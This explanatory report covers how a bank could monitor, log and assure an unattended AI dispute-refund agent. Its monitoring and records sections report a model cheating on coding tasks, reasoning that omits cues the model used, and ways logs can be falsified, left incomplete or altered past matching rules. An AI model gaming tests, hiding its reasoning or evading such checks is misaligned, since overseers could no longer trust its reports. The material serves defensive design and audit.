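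Hsu and colleagues distinguish between a firm's description of its agent, the firm's own tests, and the same tests run by a qualified outside assessor. They consider outside testing suitable for higher-risk agents, which would seem to include one that pays out $120,000 a night with nobody watching. Three of the six authors are affiliated with MLCommons, the non-profit that sponsors the scheme, so they have an interest in its adoption. The distinction is useful with or without the scheme, because an examiner can ask who ran any test.

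Banks will want to use AI to grade thousands of test cases, which raises the same question of independence. GPT-6.1 Sol graded much of the work in Bank-World, including its own. Rupawalla then had Claude Opus 5.5, another of the models under test, grade the same attempts, and the two agreed on about 97% of the single-turn criteria. Rupawalla acknowledges that agreement between graders does not prove that their grades are correct. The invented bank should ask experienced clerks to grade a random sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's grades, then use the disagreements to estimate how many errors the AI grader misses.

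## What monitoring counts when no person is watching live?

Monitoring counts as a control only if its signal reaches a person or program that has the power to stop the process and can do so before the harm is done. Otherwise it only produces a record. Knight Capital's 97 emails were accurate and early, but they protected nobody because no one was expected to act on them.

### Four layers

The hypothetical bank can monitor its dispute agent at four points. The first is before any money moves, when the payment program compares each proposed refund with the bank's records. The program checks one case at a time, so it would approve 400 plausible refunds against the same small shop.

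Software counts refunds, refusals and claims per merchant through the night and can flag totals or patterns outside the expected range. It can also count what the agent reads. The FSB's June draft suggests watching for agents that query databases they don't need or open more customer records than the task requires. The dispute agent should open about one customer file per case, so 900 files for 500 cases would need an explanation.

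The third layer is an alert to a person on call. She can investigate something that no rule describes, but she may be asleep. If she doesn't answer within a few minutes, the alert should go to a second person, and if nobody answers, the payment program should stop by itself.

In the fourth layer, staff review a sample of cases the next day.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the payment program allows at most 500 cases an hour, with one refund per case and no refund above $200. If the bank finds and stops a fault after 30 minutes, the most it can have paid out is:

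500 cases an hour × 0.5 hours × $200 = $50,000

Those 30 minutes run from the first wrong refund to the last. They include the time it takes for the alarm to go off, for somebody to respond, and for payments to stop. A bank that measures only how fast its engineer responds will underestimate its exposure.

| How the bank finds and stops the fault | Time from first wrong refund to last | Most it can pay out |
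|---|---|---|
| A check before each payment blocks it | None | Nothing |
| A threshold stops payments automatically | 3 minutes | $5,000 |
| An alert goes out after 5 minutes, and the engineer stops payments 10 minutes later | 15 minutes | $25,000 |
| The engineer sleeps through the alert, and a colleague stops payments | 30 minutes | $50,000 |
| Staff find it in the morning | 8 hours | $800,000 |

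These are upper bounds. At the usual $30 a refund, 30 minutes of payments come to $7,500. The bank's other hard limits also lower the bounds, to $25,000 in any hour and $150,000 in a night. Hard limits restrict how much a fault can cost during the time it lasts, which monitoring shortens.

Next-day review cannot limit the night's loss, because the last refund went out at 06:00, but it can help correct reversible actions. The bank can recover a duplicate refund, reopen a wrongly refused claim, and keep the agent off until engineers have fixed the fault. A clerk can decide last night's card dispute again from the same papers, so card disputes are an exception to the World Economic Forum's argument, quoted in Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop*, that systems working at machine speed "cannot be audited retroactively". But an audit does come too late for a customer who missed a rent payment.

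A sample is also poor at finding rare errors. If 4 of the 4,000 cases are wrong and clerks check 300 at random, they have about a 27% chance of finding any of them. A fault that affects one case in 20 would almost certainly show up in the same sample.

### Small faults take longer to notice

A threshold alarm can detect a fault only once it stands out from ordinary variation. The agent normally refuses 600 claims a night, or 75 an hour. If the cases are independent, the hourly count has a standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) of about 8. The bank might set the alarm at 100 refusals in an hour, roughly three standard deviations above normal. Random variation alone would then set it off about once every three months.

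A fault that doubled refusals to 150 an hour would almost certainly trigger that alarm within the first hour, but one that added 30 wrong refusals over a night would not, because the nightly number of refusals has a standard deviation of about 23. The bank would have to add up five or six nights before the excess reached three standard deviations, and by then the agent would have wrongly refused 150 or more customers. Real disputes vary more than this calculation assumes, for example after a big sale, so the delay would probably be longer.

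The bank can tell its supervisor how large a fault has to be for the monitoring to find it within an hour, a night or a week, but it can't promise one detection time for all faults.

### Most alerts will be false

Some monitors check each decision instead of counting decisions. Suppose that 4 of the night's 4,000 decisions are wrong, and that a monitor flags 90% of wrong decisions and 2% of correct ones.

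- Wrong decisions flagged: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
- Good decisions flagged: 3,996 × 0.02 ≈ 80

About 80 of the roughly 84 alerts are therefore false, even though the monitor classifies 98% of good cases correctly. Good cases outnumber wrong ones by almost a thousand to one, so the 2% of good cases it misclassifies produce most of the alerts.

If every flag went to the engineer on call, her phone would ring about every six minutes from 22:00 to 06:00. After a week she would have looked at 560 false alerts and about 25 real ones, with good reason to expect the next one to be false. Citigroup's covering desk escalated none of its 284 alerts. If the engineer dismissed half of her alerts unread, the catch rate would fall from 90% to 45%, but a test of the software alone would still show 90%.

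The bank can reduce false alarms by making the monitor flag only cases that look more clearly wrong, but it will then miss more errors. With three invented settings, the results might be:

| Setting | Wrong cases flagged | Good cases flagged | Alerts a night | Share of alerts that are real | Wrong cases missed in 30 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 5% | 204 | 2% | 6 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 84 | 4% | 12 |
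| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 38% | 48 |

The best setting depends on what a flag does. A doubtful $30 refund isn't worth waking anyone for, so the payment program can hold it until morning. At the middle setting, clerks would need less than three hours to review the 84 held cases at two minutes each. Holding the payment also makes the monitor a preventive control, because the money hasn't moved. But the clerks face the same mix of alerts as the engineer did, and may start releasing everything.

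The engineer should get a phone alert when a pattern appears, such as a sudden rise in flags. The FSB's draft describes firms setting thresholds, preferably before the system produces any results, to separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that show a significant problem. If a normal hour brings about 10 flags, the bank might accept up to 20 an hour, alert the engineer above that, and stop payments automatically above 40.

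A better agent raises the share of alerts that are false. If the agent improved from four errors a night to one, the same monitor would still flag about 80 good cases, and only about one alert in 90 would be real. So the bank should review the monitor's settings whenever the agent changes, even for the better.

### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Ordinary software can count refusals, but it can't tell whether the evidence supports a particular refusal. An AI model can read the complaint, the merchant's reply and the agent's decision, and flag a mismatch. The number of steps to check is another reason to use a model. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB's draft says an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. The draft says AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but firms and individuals remain accountable for the result.

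#### IOSCO's toolkit

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) says that the toolkit covers all types of AI, including agents, throughout their working life, and that its tools for supervisors are non-binding. The toolkit also contains metrics for tracking how firms adopt and use AI, according to Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk*.

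According to The Asian Banker, IOSCO's toolkit reports that some member authorities are experimenting with AI that assesses and oversees other AI, which IOSCO calls "AI as a judge". Shaping Tomorrow adds that IOSCO notes rising concern about control and accountability for agents. A bank can't treat regulators' experiments as approval of its own AI monitor. IOSCO may also say more later, since Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit as one part of a phased approach.

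#### How often do AI monitors make mistakes?

Published error rates vary widely with the task and what the monitor can see. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a model that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That false-alarm rate would mean about 16 false flags a night for the dispute agent. The miss rate is much less certain because, with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

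In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested a monitor on a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. They reported that the monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs.

Khatchadourian's two AI checkers did tasks more like a bank's. The better one agreed with the rules 82.6% of the time. If that rate held for ordinary disputes, it would misjudge almost 700 cases a night. None of these tests used card disputes, and newer models may do better, so the bank has to measure its own monitor's accuracy.

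A catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every case would catch 100% of the bad ones. In one of the FSB draft's case studies, a regional bank's model identified over 95% of the small-business loans that later went bad, at least three months before borrowers had trouble repaying. The case study does not give the number of healthy borrowers the model flagged.

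#### Why a monitor may share the agent's errors

Suppose a merchant's record says "left with neighbour" and the agent wrongly treats this as proof that the customer received the parcel. A monitor built on the same model will probably read the phrase the same way and approve the refusal. Using another supplier's model for the monitor gives limited protection, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

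A monitor that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent can do well in a test and still miss many of the agent's real errors. If it catches 90% of errors of every kind, 0.4 of the agent's four nightly errors get through on average. If it catches 90% of the errors staff invent for a test but only 40% of the agent's real ones, 2.4 get through.

The bank can measure how much the agent's and the monitor's errors overlap by giving both 1,000 difficult disputes with agreed answers. Suppose the agent decides 50 of them wrongly, and the monitor misjudges 10% of all 1,000. If their errors were unrelated, the monitor would approve about 5 of the agent's 50 mistakes. If it approves 25, they share many weaknesses. The cases have to be difficult because an agent that makes one error in 1,000 ordinary disputes would need about 50,000 of them to produce 50 mistakes.

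Giving the monitor different information from the agent may help more than choosing a different brand. The FSB's draft says that comparing a system with another is most helpful when the second uses different data sources or methods. The dispute monitor could take the delivery record directly from the bank's files, without seeing the agent's summary or reasons, and decide the claim before it sees the agent's decision. Withholding the reasons has a drawback, since Baker and colleagues' monitor did much better when it could read the reasoning. The bank could run one check with the reasoning and one without.

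Ordinary software can't misread "left with neighbour" as the agent did, because it doesn't interpret text. The bank should therefore keep its hard limits and counts even if its AI monitor performs very well.

### A bank that already uses an agent against fraud

The FSB draft includes a case study of an agent that proposes fraud-detection rules at an unnamed bank. The details match a system that Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) announced on 24 April 2026. CommBank (2026) says the agent works around the clock and has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The bank handles more than 20 million payments a day and sends customers more than 40,000 warnings through its app. Its analysts approve rules rather than individual payments, so they have far less to review.

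The figures are weaker evidence of how well the agent performs. CommBank says its fraud-detection technology as a whole "played a role" in the 20% fall in fraud losses, while the FSB's draft credits the agent more directly. But the fall covers July to December 2025, and the April announcement does not say when the agent began work. CommBank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) attributes a 20% fall in the same period to warnings in the bank's app. All of these measures may have helped, and losses could also have changed because criminals moved to other banks or other kinds of fraud.

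The figures also don't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. The 40,000 daily warnings equal about one for every 500 payments, but outsiders can't tell whether customers are right to take them seriously without knowing how many concerned real fraud. The share of rules that the agent helped to write measures how much the bank uses the agent, not how well the rules work. To isolate the agent's effect, the bank could run the agent's proposed rules and the analysts' own rules on the same payments, then compare how much fraud each set caught and how many legitimate payments each flagged.

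CommBank's agent also differs from the dispute agent in that it doesn't pay refunds. The case therefore supports using AI to monitor payments, but it's weak evidence that an agent can safely make payments unattended.

### What evidence should monitoring leave?

An examiner who arrives in the morning needs to see why the bank chose each threshold. For refusals, the bank might record that the agent normally refuses 75 claims an hour, that the number rarely reaches 100 by chance alone, and that the risk function approved 100 as the alarm level on 3 March. The bank should also record the date of the next review, since Citigroup left a threshold at its pandemic level for two years. In its draft, the FSB advises firms to assign monitoring to staff who did not design or build the system.

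For each alert, the bank should record when the fault began, when the alarm went off, when somebody responded and when the last payment left. The longest delay is more informative than the average. Twenty alerts with an average delay of six minutes might include one of 55 minutes. At 500 cases an hour and $200 a case, that delay would expose the bank to almost $92,000.

The bank can test the monitor and the staff who respond to it by planting errors. It can open disputes on its own test accounts and have a program submit wrong decisions on them, without telling the clerks or the engineer which cases are planted. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. Some planted cases should copy mistakes the agent really made, because errors invented by staff may be easier to spot. The bank can also plant a burst of refusals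 at 03:00 to test whether the alert wakes the engineer. It must keep all planted cases out of its real totals.

The bank also needs proof that the monitor was running. A monitor that crashed at 22:10 leaves the same empty list of alerts as a night without errors. OpenAI had software that could have warned it before the Hugging Face breach, but was not running it on the tests where the trouble began.

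One safeguard is a heartbeat, a short signal that the monitor sends every minute to show it is working. If three in a row fail to arrive, the payment program stops paying. But the monitor can send heartbeats while missing half the cases, so the bank should also compare the number of cases the monitor checked with the number the payment program handled. If the payment program handled 4,000 and the monitor checked 3,100, the bank must review the other 900 decisions by hand and explain the fault.

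## What records let a supervisor reconstruct the run?

The bank's records are good enough if somebody who wasn't there can reconstruct a case from them, such as the $140 refund at 03:12, without relying on the agent's own account. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, propose much the same test for trading agents. None of the research systems they reviewed recorded everything needed to pass, and the best recorded three of the five elements they looked for.

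### What to record for each case

For the $140 refund, a complete record might look like this.

| Item | What the record contains | Which system writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's complaint, exactly as the agent received it | Complaints system |
| Instructions | The full text and version number of the bank's prompt | Configuration store |
| Model and configuration | The supplier's version name, the settings sent and the tools available | Gateway between the agent and the model |
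| Data retrieved | The merchant's delivery record as it stood at 03:11 | System that supplied it |
| Tools called | Each request, its details, the reply, and any errors or retries | Gateway between the agent and its tools |
| Limit checks | $140 is below $200, the night's total of $78,140 is below $150,000, and the dispute has no earlier refund | Payment program |
| Action | $140 sent to the original card, with a payment reference | Payment system |
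| Time | The time of each step, from synchronised clocks | Every system |
| Identity | The agent's own account and the credential for this case | Access system |

The bank should keep its own copy of the delivery record, because the merchant may correct its copy later. It should also keep a record of every attempt at an action. During the 02:00 failure, the agent sent each refund five times, and a log that kept only the last attempt would show one ordinary payment for each refund.

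Small choices in logging software can mislead a reader. In one set of Khatchadourian's replay experiments, the software filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't find one in the agent's answer, and the logs didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. If the bank's software did this, "refuse" in the log could mean either that the agent refused the claim or that the software couldn't find a decision in its answer. The bank can avoid this by logging the agent's raw answer next to the decision the software recorded.

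When a clerk releases a case that the payment program has held, the access system should record her identity, the dispute number and the amount. A confirmation written by the agent's own software is weak evidence that a person with authority agreed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent emails a document after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the firm's authorisation system has no approval for that email.

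The bank also needs to be able to trace a false record to every case that used it, for example if it learns that one merchant sent false delivery records between 01:00 and 02:00. This is much easier when records are stored in separate, labelled fields than in plain text. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a simulated investigation in which a text search for one safety check returned 79 events, only one of them relevant. A search of labelled fields returned only the relevant event.

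### How long must firms keep their records?

The EU AI Act has the most direct rules on AI logs, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the dispute agent probably isn't one. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out.

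Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires, according to the text published by activeMind.legal, so a longer period may apply. The amendment that postponed these duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

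| Rule | Who keeps what | Minimum period | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers keep the logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers keep the logs under their control | 6 months | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| MiFID II and its companion regulation, MiFIR | EU investment firms keep data on orders and transactions, and recorded calls and messages about them | 5 years, or up to 7 for calls and messages if the supervisor asks | Since January 2018 |
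| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers keep their books, order records and business communications | 6 years for the main ledgers, 3 for many other records | Current form since 2023 |
| US Regulation E | Banks keep evidence that they followed the rules on payment errors | 2 years | In force |

Only the last of these clearly applies to the dispute agent, when it handles American debit cards. MiFID II and Rule 17a-4 would matter if the bank's investment business used a similar agent to correct trades.

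Rule 17a-4 also covers how a broker stores its records. It used to require write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase, for all electronic records. The SEC still allows that, but a broker may now instead use a system with an audit trail that lets it recreate the original record if someone changes or deletes it. Brokers have had to comply with the amended rule since 3 May 2023, according to the SEC's answers to common questions. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail covers the records that the rules require, but not drafts or every intermediate update.

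Neither the AI Act nor Rule 17a-4 settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved data and reasoning, as Ren and colleagues point out. A broker might keep a complete record of a corrected trade but no record of what the agent read before correcting it. Technical standards may eventually help, but Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

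### How a hash chain reveals a changed entry

Most proposals for tamper-evident logs rely on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a record. The same record always produces the same hash, and in practice any change produces a different one. A hash chain works as follows:

1. The software calculates a hash of the first entry and stores it.
2. It calculates the second entry's hash from that entry and the first hash together.
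3. It continues in the same way, so each hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. At regular intervals, the bank signs the latest hash with a secret digital key and lodges it with a third party, which records the time.

A toy version shows why this works. The chain starts from zero, and each new hash is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the refund in dollars and keeping the last three digits.

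| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 0 × 7 + 30 = 30 | 030 |
| 2 | $140 | 30 × 7 + 140 = 350 | 350 |
| 3 | $45 | 350 × 7 + 45 = 2,495 | 495 |

The bank signs the final hash, 495, and lodges it with a third party. Later, someone changes the second refund to $40. The second hash should now be 250, but the log still has 350, so the chain breaks at entry 2. If they replace 350 with 250, the third hash should be 795, so the chain breaks at entry 3 instead. Replacing that hash as well makes the log consistent again, but its final hash no longer matches the 495 held by the third party.

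The toy formula is easy to cheat, because changing the third refund to $745 would bring the last hash back to 495. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. They also hash the whole entry, including its time and identity, not just the amount.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, acknowledges that its hash chain can't expose a privileged user who rewrites the entire log unless an outside party holds an earlier hash. It therefore lets the operator copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can alter. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a similar weakness by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the final entry, because no later hash depended on it. Sealing the log in batches of 100 events caught that edit too.

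An intruder who controls the logging computer can still alter anything written since the bank last lodged a hash, and can write false entries from then on. If the bank lodged a hash only at 06:00, the intruder could rewrite the whole night's log. Lodging one every minute would leave about eight cases exposed.

The overhead is small. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. At 20 events per case, the dispute agent would produce 80,000 events a night, which would need about four seconds of extra computing and 41 megabytes of storage. Recording hashes for 100,000 events cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost public blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. A blockchain is useful when organisations in a dispute have never agreed on a third party to trust. A bank and its supervisor can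 agree on one in advance, so an ordinary timestamping service would probably be enough.

### Why a perfect chain may still be incomplete

A chain protects the entries in a log, but cannot show that the agent logged everything. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. Suppose that on two nights the agent logs the same 4,000 cases, but on the second it also pays a refund that it does not log. The two logs are identical and both chains are intact, so a supervisor who has only the logs cannot tell which night included the refund.

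In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the software's own hash-chain check. SWE-agent, another widely used agent, left requests out of its records without any interference. When the model requested several actions at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs, although the records looked orderly.

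Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records. One AI reader identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. So an examiner who reads the dispute agent's log closely and finds nothing odd has learned little about whether it is complete.

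### Matching the log against the payment system

The bank can check the agent's log against a record that neither the agent nor its operators can write to. Suppose the log lists 4,000 cases, with 3,400 refunds and 600 refusals, but the payment system shows 3,401 refunds. The bank then matches the refunds in the two records by dispute number, amount and card.

| Result | Refunds | Possible explanation |
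|---|---|---|
| In both records, with the same details | 3,398 | The log is correct on these payments |
| Only in the agent's log | 2 | The payments failed, or the log contains false entries |
| Only in the payment system | 3 | The log lost entries, the agent avoided it, or someone else used the agent's account |

The totals differ by only one, but five refunds need an explanation, so the bank has to match individual payments in both directions.

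The payment system has no entries for the 600 refusals, so the bank can check those against the dispute system's list of closed cases and the mail system's list of letters. It can check the agent's record of which files it opened against the customer database's access log. Zhao recommends naming such a "second writer" for every type of consequential action. A single unlogged refund would disprove the claim that the agent logs everything. To prove the claim, the bank would have to match every payment to an entry in the agent's log and provide some assurance that no payment can bypass the payment system.

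Dai and colleagues tested whether a separate ledger could expose alterations to an agent's own record. The ledger recorded everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, and the programs the agent ran. Using matching rules fixed in advance, they compared the two records and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms about invented or changed entries in 84 clean records. An attacker who knew the rules found a gap by reusing genuine sentences, which the researchers closed by changing one line of code. The tests used short coding tasks, so a bank would need to test its own matching rules.

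Detecting one planted fault required both halves of the ledger. The software changed a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The record and the model's messages therefore agreed on a false pass, and only the separate note of how the test program had ended revealed the failure. The dispute agent could face the same problem if faulty software changed a merchant's reply from "not delivered" to "delivered" before passing it on. The bank would need the merchant's original reply to detect the change.

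Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attested execution as another protection. A protected part of a processor would run the gateway that handles the agent's actions, and the hardware would sign a statement identifying the program inside. An examiner could then check that nobody had replaced the gateway with a version that skips some log entries. The researchers leave this for future work and report no measurements of its overhead. Attested execution wouldn't help if the agent could reach the payment system without going through the gateway.

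### Why a rerun may give a different answer

With complete records, the bank can reconstruct what happened at 03:12. An examiner may also want to rerun the case to see whether the agent pays the $140. The payment program should give the same answer as before if it receives the recorded proposal, limits and running total, but the agent may answer differently.

The same prompt can produce different answers, partly because suppliers' computers process many customers' requests in groups. The size of a group can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Occasionally the difference in rounding changes a word and everything after it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. With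 software that removed the effect of group size, all 1,000 answers were the same. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this software initially added about 61.5% overhead, which another team's later version cut to about 34%.

Saved calculations are another source of variation. Servers often reuse them when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, which suits agents because they resend a growing history at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 multi-step tasks on a small open model, one request at a time. Repeated runs matched exactly without reuse, but turning it on changed the output in 37% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's numbers were in a compressed format. A log of the bank's requests would not show what the server had saved from earlier ones.

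A different answer on a rerun is therefore not evidence that somebody altered the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording the model's original output and reporting how often reruns match it. If the dispute agent pays the $140 in 19 of 20 reruns, the original decision was typical. If it pays in only 8, the decision could easily have gone the other way, and the bank should check how the agent handled similar cases. The reruns have to use the original model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

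Records of repeated runs can match one another and still be faulty. Khatchadourian deleted logged actions from the records of 48 runs in which the agents had behaved consistently. The edited records still agreed perfectly with one another because the same actions were missing from each. Comparing them with a separate record of completed actions showed that all 48 were incomplete.

### How far to trust the agent's stated reasons

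Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the log may contain a clear explanation of why the agent refused a claim. That explanation is useful, but it may not describe what caused the refusal.

In experiments published in 2025, researchers slipped hints into questions. When models used the hints, their reasoning often mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time (summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026). Those models are now old, but newer ones have a related weakness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 openly available models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The study then checked whether the reasoning behind answers that followed those preferences mentioned a decision to follow them.

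All 15 models mentioned the information less often when it came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference. This matters for the dispute agent because it gets merchants' replies and customers' files through tools. However, the experiment tested opinions rather than refunds, and it measured what the reasoning mentioned, not what caused the answer.

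Studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that written reasoning tends to reflect the model's process better when the model needs it to solve the task. The agent's written steps for a complicated fee calculation may therefore be better evidence than its explanation of an easy refusal. But the same review cites 2026 evidence that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish scores for how faithfully their models' reasoning reflects what the models do. Such scores would help a bank choose a model, but they could not show whether the reasoning in a single dispute was faithful.

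Researchers disagree over whether to log the agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because suppliers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. Ren and colleagues include it as a claim to test. The second approach seems better for the dispute agent where the contract allows it, since reasoning can give investigators a lead and helped OpenAI's monitor catch more cheating. The bank should label the reasoning as the agent's own account and never use it to fill a gap in the other records.

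To test a stated reason, the bank can change the evidence and rerun the case. Suppose the agent refuses a claim and cites the words "left with neighbour". Testers run the case 20 times unchanged and 20 times without those words. If the agent refuses 18 times with the words and twice without them, the words probably influenced the refusal. A result of 12 refusals against 10 would mean little if unchanged reruns vary that much. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* advises against reporting any effect smaller than that variation.

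### Personal data, storage and suppliers' copies

A detailed log also holds a lot of personal data, some of it sensitive. The GDPR requires a bank to delete personal data that it no longer needs. Customers can ask for deletion too, but a bank may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

Deleting a whole entry would break the hash chain, so designers keep sensitive content outside it. The chain holds a hash of each complaint, and the complaint itself sits in encrypted storage. When the retention period ends, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content and logs the erasure. It keeps the entry that records the decision, so the chain can still be verified.

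Data erased by destroying keys or deleting content can sometimes be recovered. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, software derives the key for each event from a key for the whole batch, so it can recreate a destroyed event key as long as the batch key survives. To erase one customer's data, a bank would have to destroy the batch key, after first re-encrypting the other customers' data in the batch. A card number can also be recovered from a plain hash by hashing every possible number until one matches. Adding a random secret before hashing, and destroying the secret along with the content, prevents this. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether such erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

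The bank can also use the separate keys to limit what an examiner sees. If she asks about three events out of 1,000, the bank can release the keys to those three and leave the other events encrypted.

Storage is a bigger burden than the chain, but a manageable one. If documents and messages take up one megabyte per case, the dispute agent produces four gigabytes a night, or about 1.5 terabytes a year. An independent ledger could double that. The ledger Dai and colleagues built needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much space because two of the programs rewrote their whole file at every step. An independent ledger also gives the bank a second store of customers' data to protect and eventually delete.

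The model's supplier may also hold useful records. Dai and colleagues retrieved one supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their ledger exactly. Such copies are valuable because the bank can't alter them. But a supplier that deletes its copies after 30 days can't provide them for a complaint made after 60, so the contract should secure access and a suitable retention period. The bank must also pass on its deletion requests, or a complaint it has erased from its own systems may remain in the supplier's.

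## How does a firm assemble the evidence, and who checks it?

At 09:00 several departments of the invented bank hold approvals, test reports, settings, alert histories and logs in separate systems. An examiner could read them all and still not know whether the agent was under control. The bank therefore needs an evidence pack, an organised set of claims, arguments and records that it can show its supervisor. Industries where failures can kill people have built such packs for decades.

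### How an assurance case differs from a checklist

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automatic review of these cases. When the argument concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. Operators of British nuclear sites, railways and military aircraft have used safety cases, and The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* describes them as accepted best practice in the UK's safety-critical industries.

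The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, explains the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the fuel stays intact in normal operation and foreseeable faults". Smaller claims often support a larger one. Evidence consists of facts such as test results and operating data. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including its assumptions. The guide also says a safety case should state how long it is valid and clearly identify its own weaknesses, for example in the summary.

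A checklist for the dispute agent might have boxes for whether the bank has a nightly limit, whether anyone has tested it and whether the bank keeps a log. The bank could tick all three even if the agent could also credit customers' current accounts, where the limit doesn't apply. In an assurance case, the bank would have to argue that the limit caps its losses. That argument works only if the agent has no other way to move money, and once the bank has written that assumption down, somebody can check it.

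Checklists are quicker to complete and easier to compare between banks, so they suit routine steps such as starting the agent at 22:00. No banking rule in the EU, the UK or the United States appears to require an assurance case, but a bank can use one to organise the evidence that examiners already ask for.

### A case for the dispute agent

The bank's top claim might read: "On the night of 2 December 2026, the dispute agent acted only within its authority, and our controls would have stopped any material fault before it cost us more than $150,000." The bank would define the agent's authority by its approved statement of permitted actions, and a material fault as one that could cost more than, say, $5,000 in a night. In this example, clerks decide all refusals, so the losses come from wrong refunds.

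The payment program enforces the $150,000 limit and accepts no proposals after 06:00, so that figure holds even if every alarm fails. The bank could claim a lower figure, such as $25,000, but that claim would depend on the alarm and the on-call engineer working as fast as planned.

| Supporting claim | One item of evidence | When it arises | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: the agent could take only approved actions | Permissions exported from the access system, with every change that night | During the run | The agent may have had a route to money or data that nobody had listed |
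| Limits: the refund, hourly and nightly limits applied all night | The payment program's settings and full history of changes | During the run | An administrator might be able to alter both a limit and its history |
| Testing: the limits work, and the agent rarely decides a claim wrongly | The risk function's test report on the version that ran | Before release | June's test cases may not resemble December's disputes |
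| Monitoring: the alarms were working and could stop payments | Heartbeats, and a count of the cases the monitor checked | During the run | A small fault can look like ordinary variation |
| Records: the log contains everything the agent did | A comparison of the log with the records of the payment and other systems | Afterwards | An action may have left no entry in any other system |
| Accountability: a named executive accepted the remaining risk | Her dated decision, with the known problems attached | Before release | She may have relied on a summary that left out a problem |

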